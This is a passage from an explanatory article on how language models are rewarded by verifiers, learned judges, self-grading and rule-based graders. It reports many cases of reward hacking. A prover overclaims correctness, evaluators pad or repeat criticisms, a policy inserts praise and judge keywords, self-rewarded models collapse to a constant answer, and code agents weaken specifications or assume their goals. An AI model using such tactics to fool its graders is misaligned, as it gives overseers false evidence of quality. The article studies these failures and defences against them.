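Shao and colleagues therefore added a meta-verifier, which judges whether the faults in an analysis exist and whether they justify the score. Mathematicians rated some of the verifier's analyses, and the meta-verifier was trained to match their ratings. The team multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so a correct score backed by invented faults could receive no reward. The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores stayed as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier produced these quality figures,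 and the verifier had been trained to get high ratings from the same kind of model. Some of the rise could be over-optimisation, and ratings by mathematicians would be stronger evidence.

Next, the team trained a prover with the verifier's score as its reward. When asked to assess its own proofs, the prover tended to call them correct even if the verifier easily found flaws. The team therefore had it write an assessment after each proof, in the same form as the verifier's, and rewarded both parts:

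R = 0.76 · s + 0.24 · (1 − |s′ − s|) · m

Here, s is the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the score the prover gives its own proof, and m is the meta-verifier's rating of the prover's assessment. A response in the wrong format gets no reward. The table shows the highest reward a response can get, which requires m to be 1.

| Verifier's score for the proof | Prover claims 0 | Prover claims 0.5 | Prover claims 1 |
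|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 1.00 |

If the proof is worthless, the prover earns 0.24 for assessing it honestly and nothing for claiming it is correct. If the proof is half right, the prover earns up to 0.62 for an honest assessment and at most 0.50 for claiming it is fully correct. Unlike the vision-language model that learned to plant mistakes and correct them, the prover can't gain by writing a bad proof and admitting it. A half-right proof earns at least 0.38 whatever the prover claims, which is more than the 0.24 for admitting that a proof is worthless.

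This formula rewards the prover for agreeing with the verifier, which isn't always honest. If the prover notices an error that the verifier misses, lowering its self-assigned score to 0.5 reduces its reward by at least 0.12. The formula also gives the prover no reason to express doubt. Suppose a proof has a 60% chance of scoring 1 and a 40% chance of scoring 0. With m at 1, the average reward for the assessment is 0.144 if the prover claims 1, 0.12 if it claims 0.5 and 0.096 if it claims 0. The prover therefore does best to claim a perfect proof, even though the proof has a 40% chance of being wrong.

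### Labels without experts

As the prover improved, its mistakes became subtler and mathematicians needed longer to find them, so Shao and colleagues gradually replaced the experts with automatic labelling. The verifier writes many independent analyses of each new proof. When an analysis reports a fault, the meta-verifier checks it several times, and the analysis is accepted only if most of the checks confirm it. The proof gets the lowest score that any analysis gave, provided that enough of the analyses with that score are accepted. If no fault is confirmed, the proof gets a score of 1. The team discards the remaining cases or sends them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, automatic labels replaced human ones entirely, and they agreed well with expert judgement in quality checks.

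This procedure uses extra computation to maintain the generation–verification gap. If a single analysis has a 20% chance of finding a particular error, the chance that at least one of 16 independent analyses finds it is 97%. Confirming a reported fault should also be easier than finding one. But repetition doesn't help with errors that the verifier never notices. A proof with such an error enters the training data labeled as correct, and the next verifier learns to accept it.

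For the hardest problems, the finished model both wrote and judged the proofs, which raises a separate problem because the judge and the policy share the same weights. The model started with 64 proofs of each problem and 64 analyses of each proof. It then used the faults it had found to rewrite the best proofs, for up to 16 rounds or until a proof passed all 64 checks. Mathematicians graded the results. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human contestant scored 90. When it did not fully solve a problem, it usually identified the real gaps in its proof, so the training had evidently improved its assessments as well as its proofs.

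Those scores date from November 2025. AI systems have since moved from competitions to research, and in 2026 they solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, often with proofs that a program could check. Proofs in ordinary language can't be checked this way, so they still need a reader who can find the errors.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Invented faults are also common when evaluators compare two answers, because a model that guesses is right half the time. In one example from Wang and colleagues, a model compared two accounts of the causes of the French Revolution. It rightly preferred the first, but it praised that account's structure and called both accurate, whereas the human reviewer had objected to historical errors in the second. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave flawed criticism like this with 26% of its correct verdicts, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 34%, and a smaller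 model trained as an evaluator with 44%.

As a remedy, the researchers rewarded an evaluator for matching the main points of a human reviewer's criticism as well as for reaching the right verdict. They first measured the match by recall, the share of the reviewer's points that the evaluator also made. The evaluator learned to make more criticisms, since a longer list is more likely to include the reviewer's points. Its reward rose while its benchmark results got worse.

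They then switched to the F1 score, which also takes into account what share of the evaluator's points match the reviewer's. If a reviewer names two faults and the evaluator lists ten, including both, recall is 100% but the F1 score is only 33%, too low to earn the extra reward. After longer training, the evaluator got around this too by repeating the same criticism. The researchers then told the model that compared the criticisms to check for repetition first.

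Human criticisms are expensive, so Wang and colleagues also trained a second reward model to predict how well a criticism would match a human's. When they trained it only once, its accuracy declined as the evaluator's writing changed. Updating it throughout the training kept it accurate. They report that rewarding the criticisms raised a 7-billion-weight evaluator's average accuracy by 3.2 points, but averaging the seven underlying scores gives a gain of only 1.9.

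A meta-verifier has to judge criticism without a human reviewer's version for comparison, which can be difficult. On 49 examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly judged 73% of criticisms when it assessed them directly, and 92% when it compared their main points with a human's. The smaller GPT-5 mini scored 49% and 86%. DeepSeek's meta-verifier was specially trained and worked on proofs, where faults are less a matter of opinion, so it may well do better than these general models.

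In some tasks, a simple rule can replace the second judge. *OmniVerifier-M1* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained verifiers to check whether an image matches its description. The verifier drew a box around a fault instead of explaining it in words, and a program measured how much the box overlapped with the correct one. Using this overlap as the reward raised the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-8B from 65.4% to 67.1%. Having a language model compare written explanations instead raised it to 67.0%, but each reward took about a thousand times as long to compute.

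Zhang and colleagues argue that the boxes prevent reward hacking. Persuasive writing can't raise a score that a program calculates by measuring overlap. Boxes are also cheaper, but the two methods produced equally accurate verifiers, so the accuracy figures are not evidence that boxes prevent reward hacking. Someone also has to draw the correct boxes first, and a box shows where a fault is but not what it is.

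The two groups disagree about how to combine the rewards. Zhang and colleagues found that verdicts hardly improved when the verifier earned credit for locating a fault only if its verdict was correct. They did better by training the two skills as separate tasks. Wang and colleagues got worse results when they rewarded criticism that came with a wrong verdict. Their measure of good criticism may explain the difference. A criticism that leads to the wrong verdict is almost always flawed, whereas a verifier can practise drawing boxes around known faults without giving a verdict.

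### Praise aimed at the judge

A policy can also learn to add text that serves only to raise its score. Alibaba's Qwen team encountered this with *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a model that simulates computer environments, for example by predicting what a terminal will display after a command. A language model judge scored each prediction from 1 to 5 on five criteria, including factual accuracy and consistency. During training, Qwen-AgentWorld began to add statements such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" to its predictions and to repeat key terms from the judge's instructions. Both changes raised its scores without making the simulation more accurate.

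The team took three measures against this. First, a program checked the predictions for part of the data and gave each one either full marks or none. The team combined the judge's scores with these results in a ratio of nine to one. Second, the judge's new instructions separated content with only one correct form, which it had to compare exactly, from content that could reasonably vary, so praise inserted into the first kind earned nothing. Third, the software passed only the prediction to the judge, so self-praise in the policy's reasoning could not influence the score. Flattery may still have some effect in content that can vary, where scoring requires judgment.

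Asking the judge a simpler question worked less well. In one version, the judge decided whether an output could have come from a real environment. When the prediction was almost identical to the real output, the judge had no sound basis for deciding, so its verdict was mostly noise. The policy learned almost nothing from this reward.

### Is a proof easier to judge than to write?

Kong and colleagues tested the generation–verification gap on university mathematics. They asked models available in mid-2026 to write proofs and to judge 888 model-written proofs that experts had already marked. To count as right for the right reasons, a model also had to find the same errors as the experts. Another model compared the errors using the experts' notes, and human graders agreed with it 96.7% of the time.

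| Model | Valid proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected | Flawed proofs rejected for the right reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.2% | 38.7% | 32.0% |

Most of the models accepted too many flawed proofs. GPT-5.5 was stricter, but about a quarter of its correct rejections were for the wrong reasons, and it rejected 95 valid proofs, nearly always because of trivial omissions or notation. If used in training, a verifier like Claude Opus 4.8 would reward most flawed proofs, while one like GPT-5.5 would also penalise many valid ones.

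Skill at writing proofs carries over only partly to judging them. On 31 doctoral-level problems used to test both skills, the models that wrote better proofs were usually better at rejecting flawed ones (a rank correlation of 0.78 across 11 models). But they also tended to reject more valid proofs, and their overall skill at judging was only weakly correlated with their skill at writing (0.21). A model can also overlook a kind of mistake in other proofs that it rarely makes in its own. Structural errors (incomplete arguments or references to the wrong earlier step) were the main fault in only 2 of GPT-5.5's 94 failed proofs, but they accounted for 25 of the 112 flawed proofs it wrongly accepted.

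Kong and colleagues then trained their own verifier, starting from a model with 35 billion weights, and tested it on 94 proofs it had not seen. Each row of the table builds on the one above, except that the reward for both the verdict and the reasons replaces the reward for the verdict alone.

| Training or procedure | Valid proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1% | 51.6% |
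| Reward for the verdict alone | 65.5% | 67.3% |
| Reward for the verdict and the reasons | 66.1% | 72.1% |
| More proofs marked by experts | 56.8% | 79.8% |
| Repaired proofs as examples of valid ones | 81.4% | 77.0% |
| Acceptance only if all eight checks agree | 79.4% | 85.0% |

Rewarding the verifier for its reasons also improved its verdicts. Most of the additional expert-marked proofs were flawed, which made the verifier too likely to reject valid proofs. To correct this, the researchers had models repair flawed proofs by following the experts' suggestions, then added about 1,200 of the repaired proofs to the training data as valid examples. The final verifier was more accurate than GPT-5.5 on unseen proofs, although those proofs may concern problems from the verifier's training data.

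In the last step, the verifier checked each proof eight times and rejected it if any check failed. A valid proof had an 81.4% chance of passing each check, so if the checks were independent, only 19% of valid proofs would have passed all eight. Instead, 79.4% did, so the checks must nearly always agree with one another. This agreement means the rule rejects fewer valid proofs, but it also limits the errors the rule can catch. Independent checks would have let almost no flawed proofs through, but 15% passed, so most of these probably contained errors that the verifier misses nearly every time.

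## What happens when a model supplies its own reward?

A separate verifier needs its own training data, and people have to mark much of it. To avoid this work, developers can let the model being trained supply its own reward. It can grade its answers, count its most common answer to a problem as correct, or receive a higher reward for answers it is confident about. None of these methods needs an answer key, so in principle they could train models on problems whose answers nobody can mark. They often raise accuracy at first, but in long training runs the reward tends to keep rising after accuracy has begun to fall.

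### Grading its own answers

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had Llama 2 70B grade its own answers. They first fine-tuned it on 3,200 answers written by people and 1,630 examples of grading that agreed with people's rankings. The model then wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored each out of five for qualities such as relevance and clarity. The researchers trained the model to make the highest-scoring answer more likely relative to the lowest-scoring one. The improved model then wrote and graded the answers for the next round.

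GPT-4 judged the model's answers to be better than those of GPT-4 Turbo in 9.9% of comparisons after the initial fine-tuning, 15.4% after one round of self-grading and 20.4% after two. The model's grades also moved closer to people's rankings. However, its answers did not improve in mathematics or logic, and Yuan and colleagues suggest that the method mainly helps a model use its existing knowledge. Two rounds are also too few to show what happens when a model trains for long enough to exploit weaknesses in its own grading.

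Later methods tried to improve the model's judging. In *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025), the model judges each step of a mathematical solution separately. Meta-Rewarding has the model rate its own judgements and trains it on those ratings too. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), Meta-Rewarding's designers were concerned that a judge that stops improving leads to reward hacking.

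### Rewarding agreement or confidence

A model can also reward agreement among its own answers. It solves a problem many times, and every solution that ends in the most common answer earns a point. This can help because the most common answer is usually more accurate than a single answer. Suppose a model's most common answer is right on 70 of 100 problems, and the model gives it 60% of the time on those problems. On the other 30, its most common answer is wrong, and it gives the right one only 20% of the time. A single answer is then right 48% of the time. If training makes the model always give its most common answer, accuracy rises to 70%, but the model then fails every problem on which that answer was wrong.

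Confidence can serve as a reward because models tend to be less confident on questions they can't answer correctly. In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) measured how far a model's probabilities for each next token were from an even spread over its vocabulary, and used the average as the only reward. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) similarly rewards low entropy, so the reward also rises as the model concentrates its probability on fewer tokens.

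Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 mathematics problems. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 54.4% to 61.2% with the confidence reward, and to 63.6% with either true answers or majority answers. On a test of writing code, which none of the training covered, its score rose from 9.3% to 15.3% with the confidence reward but fell to 8.5% with true answers.

Some of the early gains have little to do with reasoning. Training with the confidence reward raised a smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, from 9.0% to 53.0% on MATH-500. Before this training, the model often answered chat-style prompts with repetitive nonsense, so much of the improvement probably came from learning to respond properly.

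### Why agreement pays even when it is wrong

Suppose a model solves a problem eight times and answers 12 five times and 15 three times. A majority-vote reward gives 1 point to each of the five solutions that match the most common answer and nothing to the other three, for an average of 0.625. The average would reach its maximum of 1 if all eight solutions gave the same answer, whether or not that answer was correct. If the correct answer is 15, training makes the three correct solutions less likely, and accuracy on this problem falls from 37.5% towards zero as the average reward rises towards 1.

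He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out how this develops. If p is the probability of the majority answer and β is the strength of the KL penalty, a complete update changes p to

p · e^(1/β) / (p · e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

With β at 1, the majority answer's probability, p, rises from 60% to 80%, then 92%, then 97%. A real training step achieves only part of each increase. He et al. conclude that p still approaches 1, a process they call sharpening, as long as the majority answer stays the same and each step makes it more likely.

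Their calculation penalizes distance from the latest policy. Trainers often penalize distance from the original model instead, which would stop p at 80% in this example. But with β at 0.1, the usual strength, p would still reach 99.997%, so such a penalty does little to prevent sharpening.

To observe sharpening directly, He and colleagues trained a small model on 25 problems, one at a time, with a confidence reward. On 22 of them, the model's preferred answer stayed right or wrong, and training only raised the model's confidence in it. On the other three, two wrong answers became right and one right answer became wrong.

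### From early gains to collapse

A policy can earn still more by giving the same answer to every problem. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, saw this happen with a majority-vote reward. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three collections of mathematics problems, with 32 solutions to each problem, and tested it on other competition problems. At its best, the model was about twice as accurate as before training, and on two of the collections it did about as well as a model trained on true answers.

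On the third and hardest collection, DAPO, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed as the self-reward and the KL divergence from the original model suddenly rose. After 1,200 steps, the model responded to every problem with incoherent text followed by the answer 1. Its solutions now agreed perfectly, and the reward measured only their agreement. Training on true answers continued to improve accuracy on the same problems.

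The collapse is not specific to majority voting. He and colleagues tested five rewards based on agreement or confidence, with many different training settings, and accuracy eventually fell in nearly all of them. Even with the most stable settings they found, it collapsed after about 1,000 steps. The form of the failure depended on the reward:

- **Probability of the whole solution.** The solutions became too short. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a 10-token solution has a probability of about 0.35 and a 100-token solution about 0.00003.
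- **Low average entropy.** The model repeated itself, because it can predict repeated text with great confidence.
- **Majority vote, or the confidence measure that Zhao and colleagues used.** Accuracy fell more slowly.

The starting model also affects how long the reward works. With a majority-vote reward, the base model Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by about step 200, while a Qwen model already fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning stayed stable throughout. The reward works for longer when a model's confidence predicts its correctness well from the start.

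### Delaying the collapse

Shafayat and colleagues found three ways to avoid the collapse in their runs. Two of them were stopping early, using true answers to 1% of the problems to detect the peak, and training on only the easiest third of the problems, selected without an answer key by how often the model's solutions agreed. When trained on the easiest third, the model did not collapse in three passes through the data. Its solutions soon agreed about 90% of the time, so there was little reward left to gain by cheating, though the researchers think longer training could still cause a collapse.

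The third remedy was to have the original model vote on every problem before training and store the winning answers. Training on these fixed answers was stable and about as effective as updating the votes. Because the model can't change the stored answers, it can no longer get a high reward by giving the same answer to every problem.

Freezing a judge that scores new text is riskier. When Zhao and colleagues used a frozen copy of the original model to measure confidence, the policy learned within about 100 steps to add a second, already solved problem to its response. This extra text was very predictable to the frozen model, so it scored high while accuracy collapsed. Training remained stable when the judge changed along with the policy. But He and colleagues saw the same reward eventually fail, so a longer run might have failed too.

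Small training sets also help prevent collapse. In 600-step runs, He and colleagues saw none with 32 or 128 problems, but accuracy collapsed with 512 or more. With few problems, the model can learn a separate answer to each one. Once all its solutions to a problem earn the same reward, that problem stops changing the model.

In one run with 32 problems, nearly all of the majority answers were wrong, yet the model still improved on other problems. He et al. think the training made the model favor its preferred answers more strongly, including on problems where those answers were right. Better test scores are therefore weak evidence that the rewards in training were correct.

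### A few true answers

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, asked the model "Is the answer correct?" about each of its solutions instead of counting votes. The reward was the logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to "Yes". Qwen3-4B-Base's accuracy on GSM8K rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost as quickly as when the reward was based on the true answers.

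With much longer training, accuracy dropped sharply while the reward kept rising. The solutions became formulaic, repeating the final answer or adding phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Averaging the verdicts of four different models did not prevent the collapse, because the policy learned phrases that got favorable verdicts from most of them.

Accuracy stayed stable when Rentschler and Roberts included the true answer in the judge's prompt for 10% of the problems, and declined slightly when they did so for only 1%. The policy's input never included these answers, so it couldn't distinguish the problems on which a false claim would fail.

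The logarithm may help explain why 1% was nearly enough. Suppose that without the true answer, the judge gives a right solution a 95% chance of being correct and a persuasive wrong one 99%. The wrong solution then earns 0.04 more. Suppose that with the true answer, the judge gives the right solution 99.9% and the wrong one 0.1%, so the wrong one earns 6.9 less. If 1% of the problems include the true answer, then averaged over all problems, the wrong solution gains about 0.04 from those without it and loses about 0.07 from those with it, so the right solution earns more reward. These experiments used only school arithmetic, where a judge with the true answer can hardly go wrong.

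Self-grading also keeps working for longer when answers are easy to check. He and colleagues trained models on the number puzzle Countdown and had them judge whether their own expressions reached the target number. The judgements became less accurate around training step 200, as the models began to exploit them, but then recovered, and the share of problems solved kept rising.

### When the judge shares the policy's weights

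When a model uses the same weights to generate outputs and judge them, it can gain reward by exploiting the judge's mistakes, as it can with any separate reward model, but training may also change the judge. Chen and Pan (2026) separated these two effects in Scale-RAE, a model that can both generate and assess images, in *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*. They call it self-verifier capture when the model's own reward rises while outside measures of quality fall.

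The experiment combined two kinds of judge with two ways of handling the judge's weights. The semantic judge scored how strongly the model would answer "Yes" when asked if an image matched its prompt. The denoising judge added noise to an image and scored how well the model could remove it. Each judge used either the model's original weights, kept frozen, or weights shared with the image generator that changed during training. The generator trained the same way in all four versions, with five runs of each.

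GenEval, a benchmark scored out of 100, tests whether images contain what the prompt asks for. The table's last column shows how much images for the same prompt varied, with the original model set to 1.

| Judge | Judge's weights | Change in GenEval score | Variety of images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic | Frozen | −7.6 points | 0.91 |
| Semantic | Shared | −9.4 points | 0.85 |
| Denoising | Frozen | −0.3 points | 0.60 |
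| Denoising | Shared | −0.2 points | 0.56 |

A frozen judge can't change, so the policy must have caused the 7.6-point loss by exploiting the judge's mistakes. The images still looked normal but followed their prompts less closely. In one case, a white truck became a van. Human raters who had a preference chose the original model's image as the better match 68% of the time, but saw no clear difference in visual quality. The denoising judge made the images less varied without much effect on GenEval, so a loss of variety doesn't explain the semantic judge's results.

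With shared weights, training also made the judge worse. Before training, Chen and Pan prepared 300 prompts, each with one image that matched it and one that did not, and they had the judge score these same images throughout training. At first, the judge gave the matching image the higher score with a probability of 0.812, where guessing would give 0.5. The frozen judge stayed at 0.812 because its weights did not change, while the shared judge fell to 0.630. Training did not directly adjust the shared judge to give higher scores, but it changed the judge's weights because the generator used them too.

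This fixed test is better evidence of the damage than the extra 1.8 points lost on GenEval. The GenEval score fell about four fifths as much with the frozen judge as with the shared one, so exploitation seems to be the larger problem.

A frozen judge also becomes less useful as the policy changes. Chen and Pan compared its scores with those of three outside models trained on people's preferences between images. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two judges rank the images identically and 0 when their rankings are unrelated, fell from 0.76 to 0.18. Periodically retraining the judge on new images it had labelled itself helped only briefly. The correlation peaked at 0.50 after the first retraining but at only 0.19 after the fourth, and it fell again each time.

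### Outside scores for one image in 16

Chen and Pan's fix addresses both problems. It lets the judge change with the policy for the first 250 steps and then freezes it, which prevents further damage to it. After that, scores from the three outside models replace the judge's for about one image in 16.

The full method adds two improvements. First, the frozen judge scores several noisy versions of each image as well as the finished one. Second, the software tracks how the shared weights would score each image, and sends the outside models the images that these weights rate much higher than the frozen judge does. It then uses the outside models' scores to correct the judge's scores for other images. The table gives GenEval scores for Scale-RAE and a second image generator, Show-o2.

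| Source of the reward | Images scored from outside | Scale-RAE | Show-o2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 49.5 | 73.0 |
| Frozen judge alone | None | 44.9 | 69.4 |
| Frozen judge and outside models | 1 in 16 | 54.4 | 75.5 |
| Full method | 1 in 16 | 60.2 | 79.2 |
| Outside models alone | All | 51.5 | 74.3 |
| A separate vision-language model | All | 56.0 | 76.8 |

Both generators still got worse with a frozen judge. Adding a few scores from three outside models turned the loss into a gain, but the results were worse when those models scored every image. On Scale-RAE, the outside models' scores rose more than ten times as much when they scored every image as when they scored one in 16. The generator may have exploited their mistakes too, or learned qualities that people like but GenEval doesn't measure.

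These results may not fully apply to text, since sharing weights did less harm in the language-model studies. Yuan and colleagues' model became a better judge over two rounds, and Rentschler and Roberts found little difference between a frozen judge and one that changed with the policy. Zhao and colleagues got better results with the changing judge. But these studies used different rewards from Chen and Pan's, and a judge that improves in a short run could still get worse in a long one.

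The noisy versions of each image also have no direct equivalent in a language model that writes one token at a time. Using a small amount of outside evidence is the part of the repair most likely to work for language models, because a few true answers had a similar effect on school arithmetic. Essays and advice may have no true answer, so the outside scores would have to come from people or from other learned models, which have their own weaknesses.

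## What can written rules and mechanical checkers do?

Developers can also write rules for what a good output must do and check every output against them. Some rules, such as "do not insult the user", take judgement, so a language model applies them. Others, such as "return the numbers in ascending order", are exact enough for a program to check. Both kinds of checker can give full marks to an output that follows the rules but fails at the task.

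### Constitutional AI

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, trained an assistant at Anthropic to avoid harm without any human labels of harmful answers. Instead they wrote short principles, 16 for each of two training stages. They started with a model trained only to be helpful, which tended to comply with harmful requests. The first stage worked as follows:

1. The model answered a harmful request, for example for help with breaking into a neighbour's wifi.
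2. The researchers drew a principle at random and asked the model to criticise its answer in that light.
3. The model rewrote the answer to remove the harm. It repeated steps 2 and 3 until it had four revisions.
4. The researchers fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revised answers, mixed with ordinary helpful ones.

The fine-tuning examples left out the original answer and the criticism, so the new model learned to give the revised answer straight away. This was the aim, because a harmful first answer can do damage even if the model then takes it back. In the mathematics experiments, by contrast, a model that gave its best answer first and then changed nothing had failed to learn self-correction.

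The criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions were generally less harmful than the originals. Large models did about as well when they revised without writing a criticism first. Diagnosing the problem accurately probably matters less here than in mathematics, because a polite refusal can replace a harmful answer no matter what was wrong with it. The revisions also scored lower for helpfulness.

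In the second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt, and another model estimated the probability that each was the less harmful one under a randomly chosen principle. Bai and colleagues trained a reward model on 182,831 of these comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, then used it for reinforcement learning. When the judging model reasoned before choosing, its probabilities were close to 0 or 1, and the policy learned to give extreme answers. Restricting the probabilities to between 40% and 60% helped. Under the usual reward-model formula, a 99% preference corresponds to a gap of 4.6 points between the two answers' scores, and a 60% preference to a gap of 0.4.

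Human raters found the resulting assistant less harmful than one trained on human labels of harm, at the same level of helpfulness. The comparison somewhat favours the new method because the raters were told to prefer an explained refusal to an evasive one, while the older human labels had often rewarded evasion. With too much training, the assistant became harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies to harmful prompts. Written principles did not prevent this over-optimisation, since the policy still trained against a learned reward model.

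### Breaking a policy into yes-or-no questions

A principle such as "choose the less harmful response" leaves the model to decide what counts as harmful. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) wanted tighter control over OpenAI's models. Human labels had not provided that control either. In one experiment, some annotators favoured answers that gave a US suicide hotline number, which is no use to people outside the US.

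Their method starts from a policy that assigns each kind of request one of three responses: a brief refusal, a more sympathetic refusal, or compliance. It then breaks good and bad responses down into simple statements, such as "the response contains a short apology" or "the response criticises the user's values". A language model estimates the probability that each statement is true. The total reward is

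R = R_h + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N

Here R_h is the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness, each φ is a probability from the grader, and each w is a weight. There are about 20 of these terms, and some combine several statements into a category such as "ideal". The researchers fitted the weights so that the total reward would rank sets of example responses correctly. If the helpfulness model scores instructions for a crime 2 points above a polite refusal, the other terms have to favour the refusal by more than 2 points.

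The grader needs to be a capable model. The smallest model tested judged 43.8% of the statements correctly, worse than a coin toss, and the largest judged 93.6% correctly. These results come from the same 518 responses used to refine the grader's instructions, so accuracy on new responses may be lower. If errors were independent, a grader with 93.6% accuracy would judge 20 statements about a response without a mistake only 27% of the time. Adding up many weighted terms limits the effect of any one mistake.

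The rule-based model scored 97.1 on a measure that combines safety with usefulness, compared with 91.7 for a model trained on human safety labels. But a model trained only to be helpful already scored 95.8. Training on the human labels had made the model refuse too many harmless requests, so much of the rule-based model's advantage over it came from avoiding those refusals.

### Reasoning about the rules, and rubrics

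With both methods, the finished model doesn't have to mention the rules. By contrast, Guan, Joglekar and colleagues (2024), in *Deliberative Alignment*, taught OpenAI's reasoning models to recall the relevant policy and reason about it before answering. They put the policy in the prompt, had a model reason from it, and selected good examples using a judge model that was also given the policy. Then they removed the policy from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on the examples, so it had to learn the policy to reproduce the reasoning.

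Reinforcement learning followed, with the same kind of judge scoring the answers. The judge did not see the chain of thought, because rewarding reasoning that looks compliant could teach a model to write it for show. Models trained this way can still behave unsafely, which *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) attributes to the base model.

Developers now often give the grader a rubric, a short set of criteria for a particular task. For example, under one rubric OpenAI uses to test whether its models follow its published rules, the ideal response is a single haiku and anything else fails. The rubrics made grading more accurate with little extra human work, though in theory the published rules should be enough for grading.

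Rubrics also serve as training rewards. Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam (2026), in *Learning to Present*, trained a small model to research and build slide presentations. Claude Opus 4.6 scored each slide out of 1, with a quarter of a point each for visual design, layout, typography and professional polish. Programs checked other things, such as whether every slide had a title and the right number of words. After 200 training steps, the overall score on 48 business briefs rose from 0.544 to 0.724. The score came from the same checks as the training reward, so it can't show whether an audience would prefer the slides.

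OpenAI's own rules have meanwhile become less detailed. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. A major revision on October 29, 2026 dropped much of the detailed guidance on style but kept firm safety boundaries and a ranking of whose instructions take priority. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models that take more consequential actions need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the revision's core values as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

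General values cover more situations than a list of yes-or-no statements, but they give the grader back the discretion that Mu and colleagues tried to remove. Good examples can narrow that discretion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, objects that many of the new examples have answers that are obvious for several reasons, so they don't show what the Spec requires in hard cases. If so, a model could get all of these examples right and still apply the values badly where they conflict. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), reports that OpenAI says its current models do not yet fully follow the new version of the Spec, and that the company is exploring new ways to train them on it.

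### From unit tests to proofs

When a rule is exact, a program can replace the grading model. The simplest program compares an answer with a key, though a strict comparison marks "four" as wrong when the key contains "4". For code, trainers usually run unit tests, which check the code's output on selected inputs. Suppose a model must write a function that identifies leap years, and the tests try 2020, 2023 and 2024. A function that only checks whether the year is divisible by 4 passes all three tests and earns the full reward, even though it wrongly counts 2100 as a leap year.

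A program verifier checks a program's behavior for every input. It takes the program and a specification, which is a formal statement of what the program must guarantee, and derives a list of conditions called proof obligations. It then tries to prove each one. The programmer usually has to help by adding annotations, such as a statement of what stays true each time a loop repeats.

*Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses such a verifier to provide the training reward. The model works as an agent for up to 20 turns, during which it can submit code to the verifier, read which obligations failed, run the code and revise it. Its best submission is kept.

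A plain pass-or-fail reward teaches nothing when every attempt at a problem fails. Ma and colleagues therefore give partial credit. For each category of obligation, such as conditions that must hold when the program ends, they calculate the share that the attempt proves, and then take a weighted average Ω over the categories. Suppose a task has four end conditions with a category weight of 1 and two safety conditions with a category weight of 0.5. An attempt that proves everything except one end condition earns

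Ω = (1 × 3/4 + 0.5 × 2/2) / 1.5 ≈ 0.83

The software counts the obligations before the attempt starts, so a model can't raise its share by adding easy ones.

A model can also cheat a verifier by weakening the specification or by adding what it was supposed to prove as an assumption. An integrity audit checks for both by comparing the submitted specification with the original and searching the proof for unproved assumptions. The audit's result overrides the verifier's.

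| Submission | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete proof, specification intact | 2 to 3 |
| Honest but incomplete proof | 0 to 1 |
| Changed specification | −1 to 0 |
| Nothing submitted | −1.5 |
| Assumption in place of a proof | −2 or less |

Changing the specification still earns more than submitting nothing, but never more than an honest attempt.

Ma and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 35 billion weights on DafnyBench, a collection of programs in Dafny, a language built for verification. In one task the model only had to restore missing annotations, and in the other it wrote both the code and the proof. The table shows the share of unseen problems on which its output passed both the verifier and the audit.

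| Training | Annotations only | Code and proof |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 66.1% |
| Imitation of reference proofs | 60.9% | 53.2% |
| Pass-or-fail reward | 75.2% | 71.0% |
| Partial credit and audit | 76.7% | 93.5% |

Partial credit made a large difference only on the harder task. Imitation made the model worse on both, perhaps because a finished proof doesn't show what to try when a proof is failing. For each run, Ma and colleagues reported the checkpoint that did best on the test problems, so the results for all the trained models are somewhat optimistic.

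A second model also contributed to the 93.5%. It had been trained to write annotations and then frozen, and it redid the annotations in each submission. The agent got the better of the two scores. Without this helper, the agent reached 88.7%. The agent also always works with the verifier's feedback, so its success is not evidence that it could find the same errors without it.

### Does the specification say what the user meant?

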